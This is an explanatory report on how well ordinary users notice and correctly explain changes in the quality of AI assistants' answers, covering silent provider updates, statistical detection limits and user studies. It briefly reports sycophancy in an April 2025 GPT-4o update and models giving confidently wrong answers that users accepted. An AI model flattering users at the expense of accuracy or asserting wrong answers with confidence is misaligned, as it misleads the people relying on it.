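# How well ordinary users detect and attribute changes in AI answer quality

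## What can change in an AI answer, and what it means to notice

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions with a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting one word, or piece of a word, after another. Most people use these models as a hosted service, which means the model runs on machines controlled by a provider, the company that runs the assistant and decides what its product name refers to. Users often say that an assistant's answers have become worse, lazier or more evasive, and sometimes they are right. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced one wave of complaints to three changes it had made, and credited users with leading it to faults that its internal tests had at first missed. Other complaints may come from users whose standards have risen, and many bad answers draw no complaint.

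Answer quality here means how correct, complete and useful an answer is for the task, judged by a standard independent of the user's impression. Perceived quality is how good the user thinks the answer is. One can rise while the other falls, and many parts of a hosted assistant can affect either.

### The layers behind a product name

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) describes a model's public name as a label for a configuration that the service assembles at each request. The configuration includes the model's weights, hidden instructions, misuse filters, settings, hardware and software. Providers update these on their own schedules, often without changing the name. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) makes the same observation about the services that software developers build on. A silent change is one that the provider does not tell users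 about when it takes effect.

A model's weights are the billions of numbers set during training. Pre-training happens once, takes months, and gives the model most of its abilities. Fine-tuning is a cheaper round of training that happens regularly and shapes how the model replies. A provider can also replace the model with an entirely different one and keep the old name. OpenAI tells business customers that the model behind ChatGPT's "Instant" option can change as newer models roll out.

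A provider can alter a model's answers without changing its weights by editing the system prompt, the hidden instructions placed ahead of the user's message. Anthropic once added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, that capped final replies at 100 words unless the task needed more. The company removed the line after one of its evaluations showed a 3% drop. In January 2026, OpenAI used a system prompt to give GPT-5.2 Instant a new default personality.

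Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much computation a model uses to think before it answers. More thinking generally improves the output but takes longer. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default from high to medium after its own tests showed that medium gave slightly weaker results with much shorter delays on most tasks. Users could switch back, but most kept the default.

How a service handles earlier messages affects its answers because a model does not remember a chat by itself. The service has to send those messages again at every turn, and the model cannot use anything left out when it writes the next answer. A fault in Claude Code that discarded the model's earlier reasoning made it seem forgetful and repetitive. Longer prompts can also lower quality without any fault. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) lists this effect in its classification of failures that go unseen in AI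 systems. Someone in a long chat can therefore get worse answers even when the provider has changed nothing.

Routing is the provider's automatic choice of which model answers a given message. With GPT-5.5, which preceded the current GPT-6, ChatGPT could pass a question from the quick Instant model to the slower Thinking model, and OpenAI warned that users might see no sign of this if the thinking was brief. The Decoder reported that many users found the routing opaque, and that it did not always pick the most capable model. A setting that appears to adjust only effort can also change the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, GPT-6 answers at the effort levels from Instant to Extra High, while the Pro level uses GPT-6 Astra.

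Last come the chips and the software that run the model. InfoQ (2025) relayed Anthropic's account of three faults at this level, among them a misconfigured group of servers and a compiler bug, which degraded Claude's answers though nobody had touched the model. Some variation here is ordinary. At each step the model gives every candidate word piece $i$ a score $z_i$, and the software draws one at random with probability

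$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where the temperature $T$ sets how much chance enters. The same question can thus get a good answer and then a poor one from an identical system. The scores themselves also wobble, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, explain, because servers process many people's requests together and send successive requests to different chips.

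Two studies offer evidence on how often these layers change. Ristea and Mavroudis sent one fixed prompt 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026 and recorded the label that OpenAI attached to the system behind each reply. They counted between 37 and 223 different labels per name, even for names that carry a date and are supposed to stay fixed. A new label does not necessarily mean a different answer, and OpenAI does not document exactly what the label covers. Chauvin and colleagues tested the output itself by sending the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 model services from ten providers and tracking the probabilities of the first word piece in the reply. They flagged only large shifts and found 37 across seven providers, none of them in OpenAI's 19 services. Both studies used the interface for programmers, not the consumer apps, and neither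 measured whether the answers got better or worse.

### Five things that can come apart

"Users noticed that the AI got worse" packs several claims into one sentence. It helps to take them separately:

- The answer got worse: its quality fell, on the same task, by a standard other than the user's impression.
- The user noticed, that is, judged that quality had changed when it had. This is detection; the same judgement when nothing has changed is a false alarm.
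- The user was dissatisfied. People can dislike an answer for its tone, its slowness or its length while its quality is fine.
- The user complained, by pressing a thumbs-down button, objecting in the chat or posting online. Many people who are dissatisfied just leave.
- The user explained the cause correctly. An account of what caused a bad answer, or who is responsible for it, is an attribution, and it can be wrong even when the detection was right.

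For example, a user who said during the faults InfoQ described that Claude had got worse was right. If the user added that Anthropic had weakened it on purpose to save money, that explanation was wrong, according to Anthropic.

Answers can get worse when the model stays the same but the tasks get harder. Someone starts by asking an assistant to tidy up e-mails and, as trust grows, moves on to tax questions and long spreadsheets. The user correctly notices that more of the answers are wrong, and is annoyed. Concluding that the assistant has declined is still a false alarm, since it would handle the old e-mails as well as before. *Evaluation Blindness* groups silent provider updates, changed inputs and overlong prompts under "model drift", and they do look alike to someone who sees only the outputs. The obvious way to tell them apart is to ask the assistant an old question again several times.

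The reverse happens when a new model is better but has a colder tone. Accuracy rises, satisfaction falls, and users complain. Those who call the model curt are right, but a complaint that it has become stupid is a false alarm. For some tasks, though, such as practising a hard conversation, warmth is part of what makes an answer useful, so the colder model is worse at them. OpenAI has said that moving to a higher effort level in GPT-5.6 Sol should not feel like switching to a model with its own tone. A consistent tone spares users some false alarms, but it also removes a clue that something behind the answer has changed.

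The most awkward case is a worse model that flatters. Its answers agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, which is called sycophancy, and users may be happier with them than before and so may not complain. Something close to this happened in April 2025, when GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, became unusually agreeable without a change of name. Ristea and Mavroudis recount that OpenAI blamed a training update that gave too much weight to short-term signs of user approval, and withdrew it within four days. Users did notice that time, but they noticed the fawning manner, which is easier to see than slightly worse advice.

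### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

In the summer of 2023, many enthusiasts were convinced that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had gotten worse. A popular theory was that OpenAI had degraded it to save on computation, which OpenAI denied. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions, and many readers took the result as proof that GPT-4 had gotten worse.

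One test asked GPT-4 whether a number was prime. In the first version of the paper, its accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, figures that Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported to a wide audience. In AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. They tried 500 composite numbers (numbers with smaller factors) and found that the March version called nearly every number prime and the June version called nearly every number composite. The model's default answer had changed, which looked like the loss of a skill because the original test included only primes.

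Chen and colleagues then revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. A system that always gives the same answer, such as "composite", scores 50% on such a balanced list, which is close to GPT-4's June score. The March version scored well above that, so it must have had some ability to tell primes from composites. The choice of composites probably explains most of the disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor, who used products of two primes with no factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the range, so they included many even numbers and multiples of five, which are easy to rule out as primes.

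The prompt asked the models to reason step by step. In March, this raised GPT-4's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. In June, it made no difference, because the model skipped the steps and gave only the answer; the average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4.

The code test is more informative about ordinary use. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy programming problems and sent each reply, unedited, to an automatic judge. The share of GPT-4's replies that ran and passed fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started to wrap its code in formatting marks, probably to display it neatly in a chat window, and the marks broke the program. With the extra text removed, 70% of the June version's solutions were correct, up from 52% for the earlier version. The June version was therefore better for someone reading code in a chat window, but broken for someone who had asked for code only and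 whose software fed the reply straight into another program.

Narayanan and Kapoor's general objection was that a change in behaviour is not the same as a loss of capability. Fine-tuning can bring out an ability or suppress it, and a model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another. The objection holds for the code test, and it is a fair warning about the primes even after the revision, since a different wording might have brought the steps back. It is less of a correction to users, however. AI as Normal Technology itself points out that people work out prompts that suit their own tasks, and that those prompts stop working when the behaviour shifts. Those users still have a problem, even if the model has kept the ability.

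The study showed that the answers had changed between two dated versions on tasks the researchers chose. It included no users, so it could not show whether the people complaining that summer had noticed these changes, other changes, or none.

### Better on average, worse at some things

In July 2023, OpenAI conceded that, although most metrics had improved, performance on some tasks might get worse (quoted in Scientific American). Research from 2026 has measured such changes by tracking individual questions from one version to the next.

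Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, borrowed a tool from clinical psychology, where it serves to judge whether a patient has changed by more than measurement error would explain. Two pairs of small open models, whose weights anyone can download, answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions in physics, law, psychology and economics, ten times each. For every question Cacioli computed

$$\mathrm{RCI} = \frac{p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}}}{S_{\text{diff}}},$$

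where $p$ is the share of the ten tries that were correct and $S_{\text{diff}}$ is the standard error of the difference. A value beyond 1.96 in either direction counted as a reliable change.

Llama 3.1 beat Llama 3 by 1.6 points overall, but its answers reliably improved on 11.0% of the questions and reliably got worse on 10.3%. In physics, more answers got worse than improved. Qwen 3 beat Qwen 2.5 by 2.8 points but did worse in law. The Llama result is firmer because when Cacioli shuffled the version labels at random, chance could produce as many losses as Qwen 3 showed, but not as many as Llama 3.1 showed.

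Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted the questions that an old version got right and its successor got wrong. Across five updates of small open models, the new version missed between 25% and 29% of the questions the old one had answered correctly on a broad knowledge test. Gemma 2 scored 14.2 points higher than Gemma 1.1 on that test but still missed about a quarter of the questions Gemma 1.1 had got right. On school-level mathematics problems, the losses ranged from 2.6% to 23.6%, depending on the update. These rates rest on one answer per question, so they include some noise. In Cacioli's data, a quarter of the changes seen in a single try were not reliable over ten tries.

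All of those models are far smaller than the ones behind commercial assistants. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) included commercial models in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, which covers the narrow task of grading how relevant a text passage is to a search query. With the prompts kept fixed, going from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with human graders from 55.8% to 35.6% when the prompt asked for a grade directly, but raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% when the prompt had the model work through a list of questions about the passage. The passages were the same in both cases, so the direction of the change depended on how the person had set up the request.

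A user's own experience of an update is a weighted average,

$$\Delta_u = \sum_k w_{u,k}\,\Delta_k,$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the change in quality on one kind of request and $w_{u,k}$ is the share of that kind in what the user asks. A benchmark uses different weights. Suppose, to make up a simple example, that an update gains four points in law, psychology and economics and loses four in physics. With equal weights the new model is two points better. For a student who asks about physics four times out of five, and about the other subjects the rest of the time, it is 2.4 points worse, and "it got worse for me" is a true report about a better model.

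## How large a decline one person could notice

An update can make an assistant worse for one person even if it improves the assistant on average. That person has to notice the decline from a few answers a week, some of which would have been bad anyway. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal among noise, can be used to work out how hard this is.

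### Sensitivity and criterion

*Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) lays out the simplest version of the theory, in which an observer receives some evidence on each occasion and answers "signal" if the evidence passes a threshold. Here the occasion is a week of using an assistant, the signal is a decline in quality, and the evidence is the number of bad answers. If quality has fallen, a user who says so scores a hit and a user who says nothing scores a miss. If quality has not fallen, saying that it has is a false alarm and saying nothing is a correct rejection.

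How often each of these happens depends on two things. Sensitivity is how well the evidence separates changed weeks from unchanged ones. The usual measure, in the form that *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* gives it, is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $H$ is the hit rate, $F$ is the false-alarm rate, and $z$ turns a rate into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. If a user's hits are no more frequent than their false alarms, $d'$ is zero. The criterion is how much evidence the person demands before saying "worse". It depends partly on what mistakes cost: someone who uses an assistant to check contracts has reason to be suspicious early, while someone who asks for recipes can afford to wait. It can also move over time, as people get used to better answers.

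The number of real changes people catch shows little about how well they detect change unless false alarms are counted too. Skinner and Giesbrecht make this point about experiments in which people watch for rare events, such as an odd jump of a clock hand, and catch fewer of them as time passes. False alarms should rise if the watchers are seeing less well, and fall if they have become reluctant to report. A count of users who complained after a real decline has the same problem, because some of them would have complained that week anyway.

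### Twenty answers a week

Suppose that a user gets 20 answers a week, that 80% of them are good, and that the share then falls to 75%. Suppose also that the user judges every answer correctly. The decline adds one bad answer to an average week, making five instead of four. The chance of getting $k$ or fewer good answers is

$$P(X \le k) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{20}{i} p^i (1-p)^{20-i},$$

with $p$ equal to 0.80 before the decline and 0.75 after it. A user who calls a week "worse" when 13 or fewer answers are good catches the decline in about 21% of weeks and raises a false alarm in about 9% of unchanged ones. A different criterion moves both rates together:

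| Says "worse" at | Hits, in declined weeks | False alarms, in unchanged weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 11 or fewer good answers | 4% | 1% |
| 12 or fewer | 10% | 3% |
| 13 or fewer | 21% | 9% |
| 14 or fewer | 38% | 20% |
| 15 or fewer | 59% | 37% |

Sensitivity is nearly the same in every row, with $d'$ between 0.55 and 0.59. The figures come from the exact formula because the usual normal approximation understates uncertainty in small samples, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. Without a correction, that approximation would put the 9% false-alarm rate below 5%.

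With a false-alarm rate of about 9% a week, a user whose assistant has not changed can expect four or five false alarms a year. Among a million such users, about 87,000 would get seven or more bad answers out of 20 in any given week by chance. If a decline of this size occurred in one week out of ten, only about one in five of a user's alarms would be right.

The user could count for longer. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, presents formulas for planning how many questions a comparison of two models needs, and the standard one for two separate sets of answers is

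$$n = \frac{\left(z_{0.975}\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + z_{0.80}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

$n$ is the number of answers in each period, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two shares of good answers, and $\bar p$ is their average. The $z$ values, about 1.96 and 0.84, are the conventional ones for a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% takes about 1,094 answers in each period. At 20 answers a week, that is more than a year on each side of the change, and the provider may well have changed something else by then. Detecting a fall from 80% to 60% takes about 82 answers in each period, or roughly four weeks.

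A user who already knows the old rate from long experience needs fewer answers to detect a decline. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, derived the limit for automatic monitors. With a known baseline of 80% and a 5% false-alarm rate, a monitor that sees 20 answers has an 80% chance of detecting a drop only if the drop is about 24 points. With 120 answers the smallest detectable drop is about 10 points, and with 360 about 5. Each repeated check adds another chance of a false alarm, so keeping the total risk at 5% over 67 checks raises the threshold for 20 answers from 24 points to 38.

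Real users do not run tests like these. In *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, Wang, Wu and Wu (2026) studied how people judge by intuition whether something has changed. Thirty participants saw red and blue balls one at a time and, after each ball, estimated the probability that the source had switched from a mostly red urn to a mostly blue one. They knew how likely a switch was and how much the urns differed, so the researchers could calculate the correct answer. When the chance of a switch was 1% per draw, participants behaved on average as if it were 3.7%; when it was 10%, they behaved as if it were 6.5%. They tended to overreact when switches were rare and each ball was weak evidence, and to underreact when switches were common and the evidence was strong.

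In the noisiest condition of that experiment, a blue ball was 1.5 times as likely after the switch as before it. In the 20-answer example, a bad answer is only 1.25 times as likely after the decline (25% against 20%). So if real declines are rare, the user is in a situation like the one where participants saw changes that had not happened. This is only an analogy, because users, unlike the participants, aren't told how often changes occur.

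### Declines that are easier to notice

Some faults are much easier to notice than their effect on average quality suggests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fault makes one answer in 100 switch to the wrong language, which used to happen once in 10,000. Average quality falls by only about one point. But a user who says "worse" at the first such answer catches the fault in 18% of weeks, almost as often as in the five-point example, and raises a false alarm in only 0.2% of unchanged weeks. Among a million unaffected users, that makes 2,000 false alarms a week instead of 87,000.

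A fault that affects only some users is also easier for those users to notice. A five-point decline for everybody lowers the average as much as a 20-point decline for a quarter of users and no change for the rest. In the second case, the affected users go from 80% good answers to 60%, and the criterion of 13 detects this in 75% of weeks. If they complain, the other users can truthfully reply that the assistant works fine for them.

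The same fault is much harder to notice if it affects only a small share of everyone's requests. When a fraction $f$ of a user's answers come from the worse version, the average drop is multiplied by $f$, and the number of answers needed to notice it grows roughly as $1/f^2$. If a tenth of requests are affected, the user needs about a hundred times as many answers. The share also matters for statistical tests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) plots how well several tests detect that a service has replaced an open model with a compressed copy, as the copy answers a growing share of requests.

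Repeating the same tasks removes the noise from which questions happen to come up, but the model's answers to each question still vary by chance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that, when two models answer the same questions, this variation typically adds more noise than the selection of questions does. Asking each question several times and averaging the results therefore makes a comparison much more sensitive.

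*GardenBench* (2026) is a small benchmark meant to be cheap enough to run daily. In a trial from July 20 to 28, 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's score dipped slightly between July 26 and 27, and on July 29 OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release. The benchmark may have detected a real change, but this was one slight dip in nine days, and scores fluctuate from day to day.

Monitoring tools can also use evidence that someone reading the answers never sees. Chauvin and colleagues compared word probabilities from each run of 24 hourly samples with those from the next. They still had to choose a criterion for detecting a change, and they required a shift to be both large and unusual compared with that service's past variation. When they asked two of the providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, about suspected changes, both replied that they could not share details, so even an observer with good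 monitoring tools may be unable to confirm a change.

### A test for model decline

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, developed repetition into a formal test. They work at Amazon, and their question was whether a model gets worse when engineers make it cheaper to run, for instance by storing its numbers with fewer digits. The old and new versions answer the same questions, and a program marks every answer right or wrong. The test ignores the questions on which the two versions got the same mark. Let $b$ be the number that the old version got right and the new one got wrong, and $c$ the reverse. The test uses

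$$\hat q = \frac{b}{b+c},$$

the share of disagreements that went against the new version. If both versions are equally accurate, each disagreement is like the toss of a fair coin. The test calculates the probability of getting $b$ or more losses in $b+c$ tosses, and if that is small enough, say below 5%, it concludes that the model has got worse.

One cheaper version of the small model Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.79 percentage points lower than the original on 25,282 questions. It got about 1,240 questions wrong that the original got right, and about 1,040 right that the original got wrong, so the two differed on about 9% of the questions. If the versions were equally good, an imbalance that large would occur about once in 59,000 tries. The test also flagged a drop of 0.3 points in a larger Llama model, but that result is weaker. It would occur 2.5% of the time if quality were equal, and the researchers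 count a drop as detected if any of three variants of the test flags it, which can push the false alarm rate above 5%.

The researchers also ran the unchanged small model again. The grade differed from the first run on 1.3% of the questions, and on as many as 2.8% with different hardware or serving software, because tiny rounding errors can change an answer. About as many answers improved as got worse, so the test correctly detected no change. A user who sees the assistant fail a question it once answered correctly doesn't know how many other answers have improved.

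A user could detect a decline with fewer tasks by repeating the same ones before and after. If one answer is right and the other wrong on 10% of tasks, detecting the fall from 80% to 75% takes about 310 tasks, each done twice, instead of 1,094 answers in each period. In ordinary chat, the two answers may disagree more often. Kübler and colleagues found about 20% disagreement from one unchanged model just by allowing some randomness in its choice of words, and at that rate the user would need about 630 tasks. They also found that 5,604 of the 12,032 questions in one benchmark got the same mark in all ten such runs, and they recommend dropping questions like these. Old prompts are therefore useful as a check if the assistant sometimes gets them wrong.

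Few people keep such a list, but the main problem is that users lack an answer key and access to the old version, which a hosted service may no longer offer. Their questions also change from week to week, and a user who starts testing because of a bad week is starting at an unusual time.

### Adding up many users' reports

Weak evidence from individual users can become strong when combined. In *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019) show that a group should raise the alarm when the share of members reporting a signal passes a quorum set between the individual false-alarm rate and the individual hit rate. In the running example, the quorum would be between 9% and 21%. With 100 independent users and an alarm at 15 reports, the group catches the five-point decline in about 96% of weeks and raises a false alarm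 in under 3%. A majority vote would almost never catch it, because four in five users don't notice a real decline.

This works only for someone who knows how many people could have reported a problem. A forum shows the complaints but not how many users didn't complain. If one in a hundred users who had a bad week posted about it, a million users would post about 870 complaints a week by chance alone, with no change in the assistant, and about 2,140 during the five-point decline. A provider that tracks the usual number could see the increase, but a forum reader would find more complaints than they could read in either case.

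The calculation also requires that users make up their minds separately. If any two users' reports have a correlation of $\rho$, then $N$ reports carry about as much information as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.05, a thousand reports are worth about 20. Reading other people's complaints creates such a correlation, and it can shift the criterion as well. If a popular post moves its readers from 13 good answers to 15, their false-alarm rate goes from 9% to 37%, and it does so for all of them in the same week.

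*Making better decisions in groups* says that people adopt the views of others either to fit in or because they believe that others know better. The second reason seems more likely here, because a user who has seen 20 answers has good reason to think that a crowd knows more. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* notes that earlier research found that talking to others sometimes improved estimates and sometimes led to herding. Users add evidence when they share a prompt that others can try, rather than repeat that the model feels lazy.

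A case from medicine shows how large the effect of publicity can be. In 2017 New Zealand moved 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted the adverse reaction reports sent to the national monitoring centre. There were about 6 a month from October 2017 to February 2018. Newspaper stories about patients with side effects raised the average to 25.5, and it later fell back. When television bulletins covered the subject in September 2018, it rose to 79. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the bulletins had mentioned, rose from 0.4 a month to 24.

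The waves followed the news rather than the switch. MacKrill and colleagues attribute them to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect harm feel it, or blame the drug for symptoms they would have had anyway. Some patients may also have had a real problem for months and learned only from the news that others had it too, or that they could report it. Monthly counts cannot distinguish between these explanations. A burst of complaints about an AI assistant could likewise reflect users' expectations or a real problem they had not reported before.

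### Decline within a long conversation

These calculations assume that users can tell a good answer from a bad one. If they recognise only half of the bad answers, a fall from 80% to 75% looks to them like a fall from 90% to 87.5%, and the conventional test needs about 2,500 answers in each period instead of 1,094.

Şenol's study, from November 2026, shows how this can hide even a very large decline. It tested three models, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, on 100-turn conversations in which they had to track something, such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses. Each turn reported new events and asked a question with an exact answer. When the models received the whole conversation, accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. Harder questions did not cause the decline. In conversations that stayed easy throughout, accuracy over the last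 80 turns was between 10% and 14%, but it was between 82% and 86% when the model instead received a correct summary of the current state with each question.

About 14 marked answers from each stage would be enough to reveal a drop from 60% to 10%. Without the marks, the replies showed little sign of the decline. Şenol scored GPT-4o mini's replies for coherence (whether consecutive reasoning steps avoided contradicting each other) and stability (whether repeated attempts at the same turn came out alike). As accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47, and stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A model that has the wrong figure for a warehouse's stock can still reason from it without contradicting itself, and do so the same way every time.

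A second experiment in the study tested whether a model's own earlier replies make it less accurate, using 48 school mathematics problems whose details arrived over four to nine turns. GPT-4o mini solved 90% of the problems when it saw only the user's messages and 69% when it also saw its own replies. Mistral 7B fell from 35% to 6%. Llama 4 Scout fell from 96% to 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. The long conversations do not isolate the effect of the model's own replies, because the summary also shortened the text and corrected earlier mistakes.

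These models are old or small, and one newer open model, Gemma 4 31B, was left out because the long tasks were too easy for it, so the size of the collapse is weak evidence about the best assistants of late 2026. Şenol tested automatic signals, not human readers. A person who knows roughly what is in the warehouse might catch the first wrong figure. Someone who relies on the assistant for that information could put the current facts into a new chat, ask again and compare the answers.

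## Whether people see the faults in a single answer

A user who recognises only half of an assistant's bad answers needs more than twice as many answers to notice a decline as one who recognises them all. The share people recognise depends on the kind of fault. The most direct way to measure this share is to plant faults in answers and ask people to rate those answers.

### Planted errors

Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024), in *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*, ran two such studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read ten questions with one answer each and rated the answers on four-point scales. The researchers wrote the answers, starting from GPT-3.5 summaries, so they knew what was wrong with each one.

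The first study had 96 participants and tested factual errors and bad sources. In one question, someone who likes hiking and Malbec wine wanted to combine them. The correct answer recommended Mendoza in Argentina. The false one recommended the Penedès region of Catalonia and praised its Malbec, though the region does not produce any. Each answer had versions with and without a link. The link under the false answer led to a real page about wine tours in Penedès that did not support the claim.

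Participants did not rate the false answers noticeably lower. Ratings of correctness, confidence and satisfaction clustered at 3 and 4, the top of the scale. Missing or misleading links had no detectable effect on any of these ratings, and factual errors had none on confidence or satisfaction. The paper's table gives a p-value of 0.014 for the effect of factual errors on rated correctness, below the study's threshold of 0.05, but its text reports no significant effect. The discrepancy matters little because, with 960 ratings, that p-value means the errors explained about 0.5% of the variation in rated correctness, below the 1% at which the researchers call an effect small.

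The second study, with 27 participants, tested one-sided and incomplete answers to broad or contested questions. One question was about how the Watergate scandal affected Richard Nixon's legacy. A balanced answer described both the disgrace and the later partial recovery of Nixon's reputation, another mentioned some achievements but focused on the scandal, and a third covered only the scandal. This time, participants rated the faulty answers lower. The fault had a medium effect on how diverse they found the answer and how clearly they thought it set out different views, a small effect on perceived balance, and a small to medium effect on satisfaction.

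Readers can often tell from the text alone that an answer covers only one side, but not that a fluent sentence about Catalan Malbec is false. Participants in the first study said they knew little about most of the topics. Those who said they knew a topic were not measurably better at telling true versions from false ones, although self-ratings are a rough measure of knowledge.

The comparison between the two studies is not quite fair, however. PhD students had checked the one-sided answers beforehand, and the researchers dropped two questions on which the intended difference did not appear. The factual errors were not screened this way. The errors' effect on ratings also varied by question, so participants may have caught some of them.

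Łajewska and colleagues meant the errors to be easy to detect, and they expect real ones to be harder. But participants earned three dollars for the whole task and had no use for the answers, so they had less reason to check them than someone planning a trip would.

Participants also explained their satisfaction ratings in writing, and many who noticed a fault were satisfied anyway. In the first study, 60 of the 156 comments that mentioned missing information came with a low rating, as did 4 of the 21 that mentioned a missing source. Of the 185 comments that praised an answer for things like coherence, fluency or detail, 178 came with a high rating.

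### Silence in real conversations

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, looked for faults and users' reactions to them in ordinary use, drawing on 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. Researchers built that collection by giving people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish their chats. The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024 and mostly involve GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Potts and Sudhof called a failure visible if the user reacted to it, for example by correcting the AI, complaining or repeating the request, and invisible if the user gave no overt sign that something had gone wrong.

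Of the 100,000 conversations, 62,557 contained a failure. The failure was invisible in 79% of these and visible in 12%. The other 9% were mixed, meaning that the user reacted to some problems but not others. The most common pattern was what Potts and Sudhof call the walkaway, in which the conversation stops while the user's need is still unmet. In two other patterns that were also very common, the AI answered a slightly different question from the one the user had in mind, or it gave a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepted it.

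The 79% may include failures that users noticed but didn't mention. In 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message, so there was no later turn in which to object. In the longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%. Even in these, a programmer who sees that the code is useless may close the window and try another tool, and the log will look just like that of someone who copied the code and never found out.

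AI models also made the labels. Three models first tagged each conversation with signals, such as a factual error or a correction by the user. Claude Opus 4.6 then classified the conversation from these tags, without rereading it. Potts and Sudhof argue that these models can judge the old answers reliably because they are much more capable than the models that wrote them.

To check the labels, GPT-5.4 also classified 10,000 of the conversations. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The two models reached 0.84, which is high, but both worked from the same tags. When the models read the conversations directly, kappa was only 0.62, and for the walkaway pattern it was 0.16, not much better than chance. Agreement between two models also doesn't show that the users would have called these conversations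 failures. The figure of 62,557 depends on a strict standard, under which an answer can fail for not fully meeting the need that the AI judge inferred.

Potts and Sudhof then tested whether the results hold for newer models by having OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer the messages from 2,000 of the single-message conversations. The failure rate dropped from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures again counted as invisible, which Potts and Sudhof take as a sign that the problem persists. But no user saw the new answers, so nobody could have objected to them. The rerun is therefore good evidence that newer models fail less often on such requests, but it doesn't show whether people notice the remaining failures.

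Some users object much more than others. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, had an AI model grade how skilfully users worked with the assistant in about 27,000 WildChat conversations from May 2023 to July 2025. They set aside two unusual batches, one apparently from a bot in a gaming group's chat, which left about 21,000 conversations. Fluent users refined their requests over several turns and questioned the answers, while the least fluent tended to accept the answers they got.

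| | Most fluent users | Least fluent users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 64% | 24% |
| Of those, visible | 59% | 12% |
| Of those, invisible | 22% | 86% |
| Of those, mixed | 19% | 2% |
| All conversations with a failure that drew no reaction | 26% | 21% |

The most fluent users ran into more failures partly because they asked for harder tasks, which averaged 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, against 1.5 for the least fluent. They reacted to a much larger share of the failures, but were about as likely as the least fluent to end up with at least one they had not reacted to (last row, derived from the others). Skill seems to have helped them keep up with harder tasks more than it helped them avoid unseen errors.

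The link between fluency and visible failure is also partly built into the method. Potts and Sudhof graded fluency from the same transcripts they labelled for failure, and users scored higher for pushing back, which also makes a failure visible. Fluency still predicted visible failures in a regression that controlled for the length of the conversation and the complexity and subject of the task, but that does not remove the overlap in definitions. They also graded behaviour in single conversations with anonymous users, so the results do not show that people become better at spotting faults with experience.

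### Feeling helped

Conversation logs show how users reacted to answers, but not whether the answers helped them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) compared how much programmers thought AI helped them with how much it measurably did. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 experienced programmers, who supplied 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

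Before the tasks, the programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Outside experts made the same mistake. Those in economics had predicted savings of 39%, and those in machine learning 38%.

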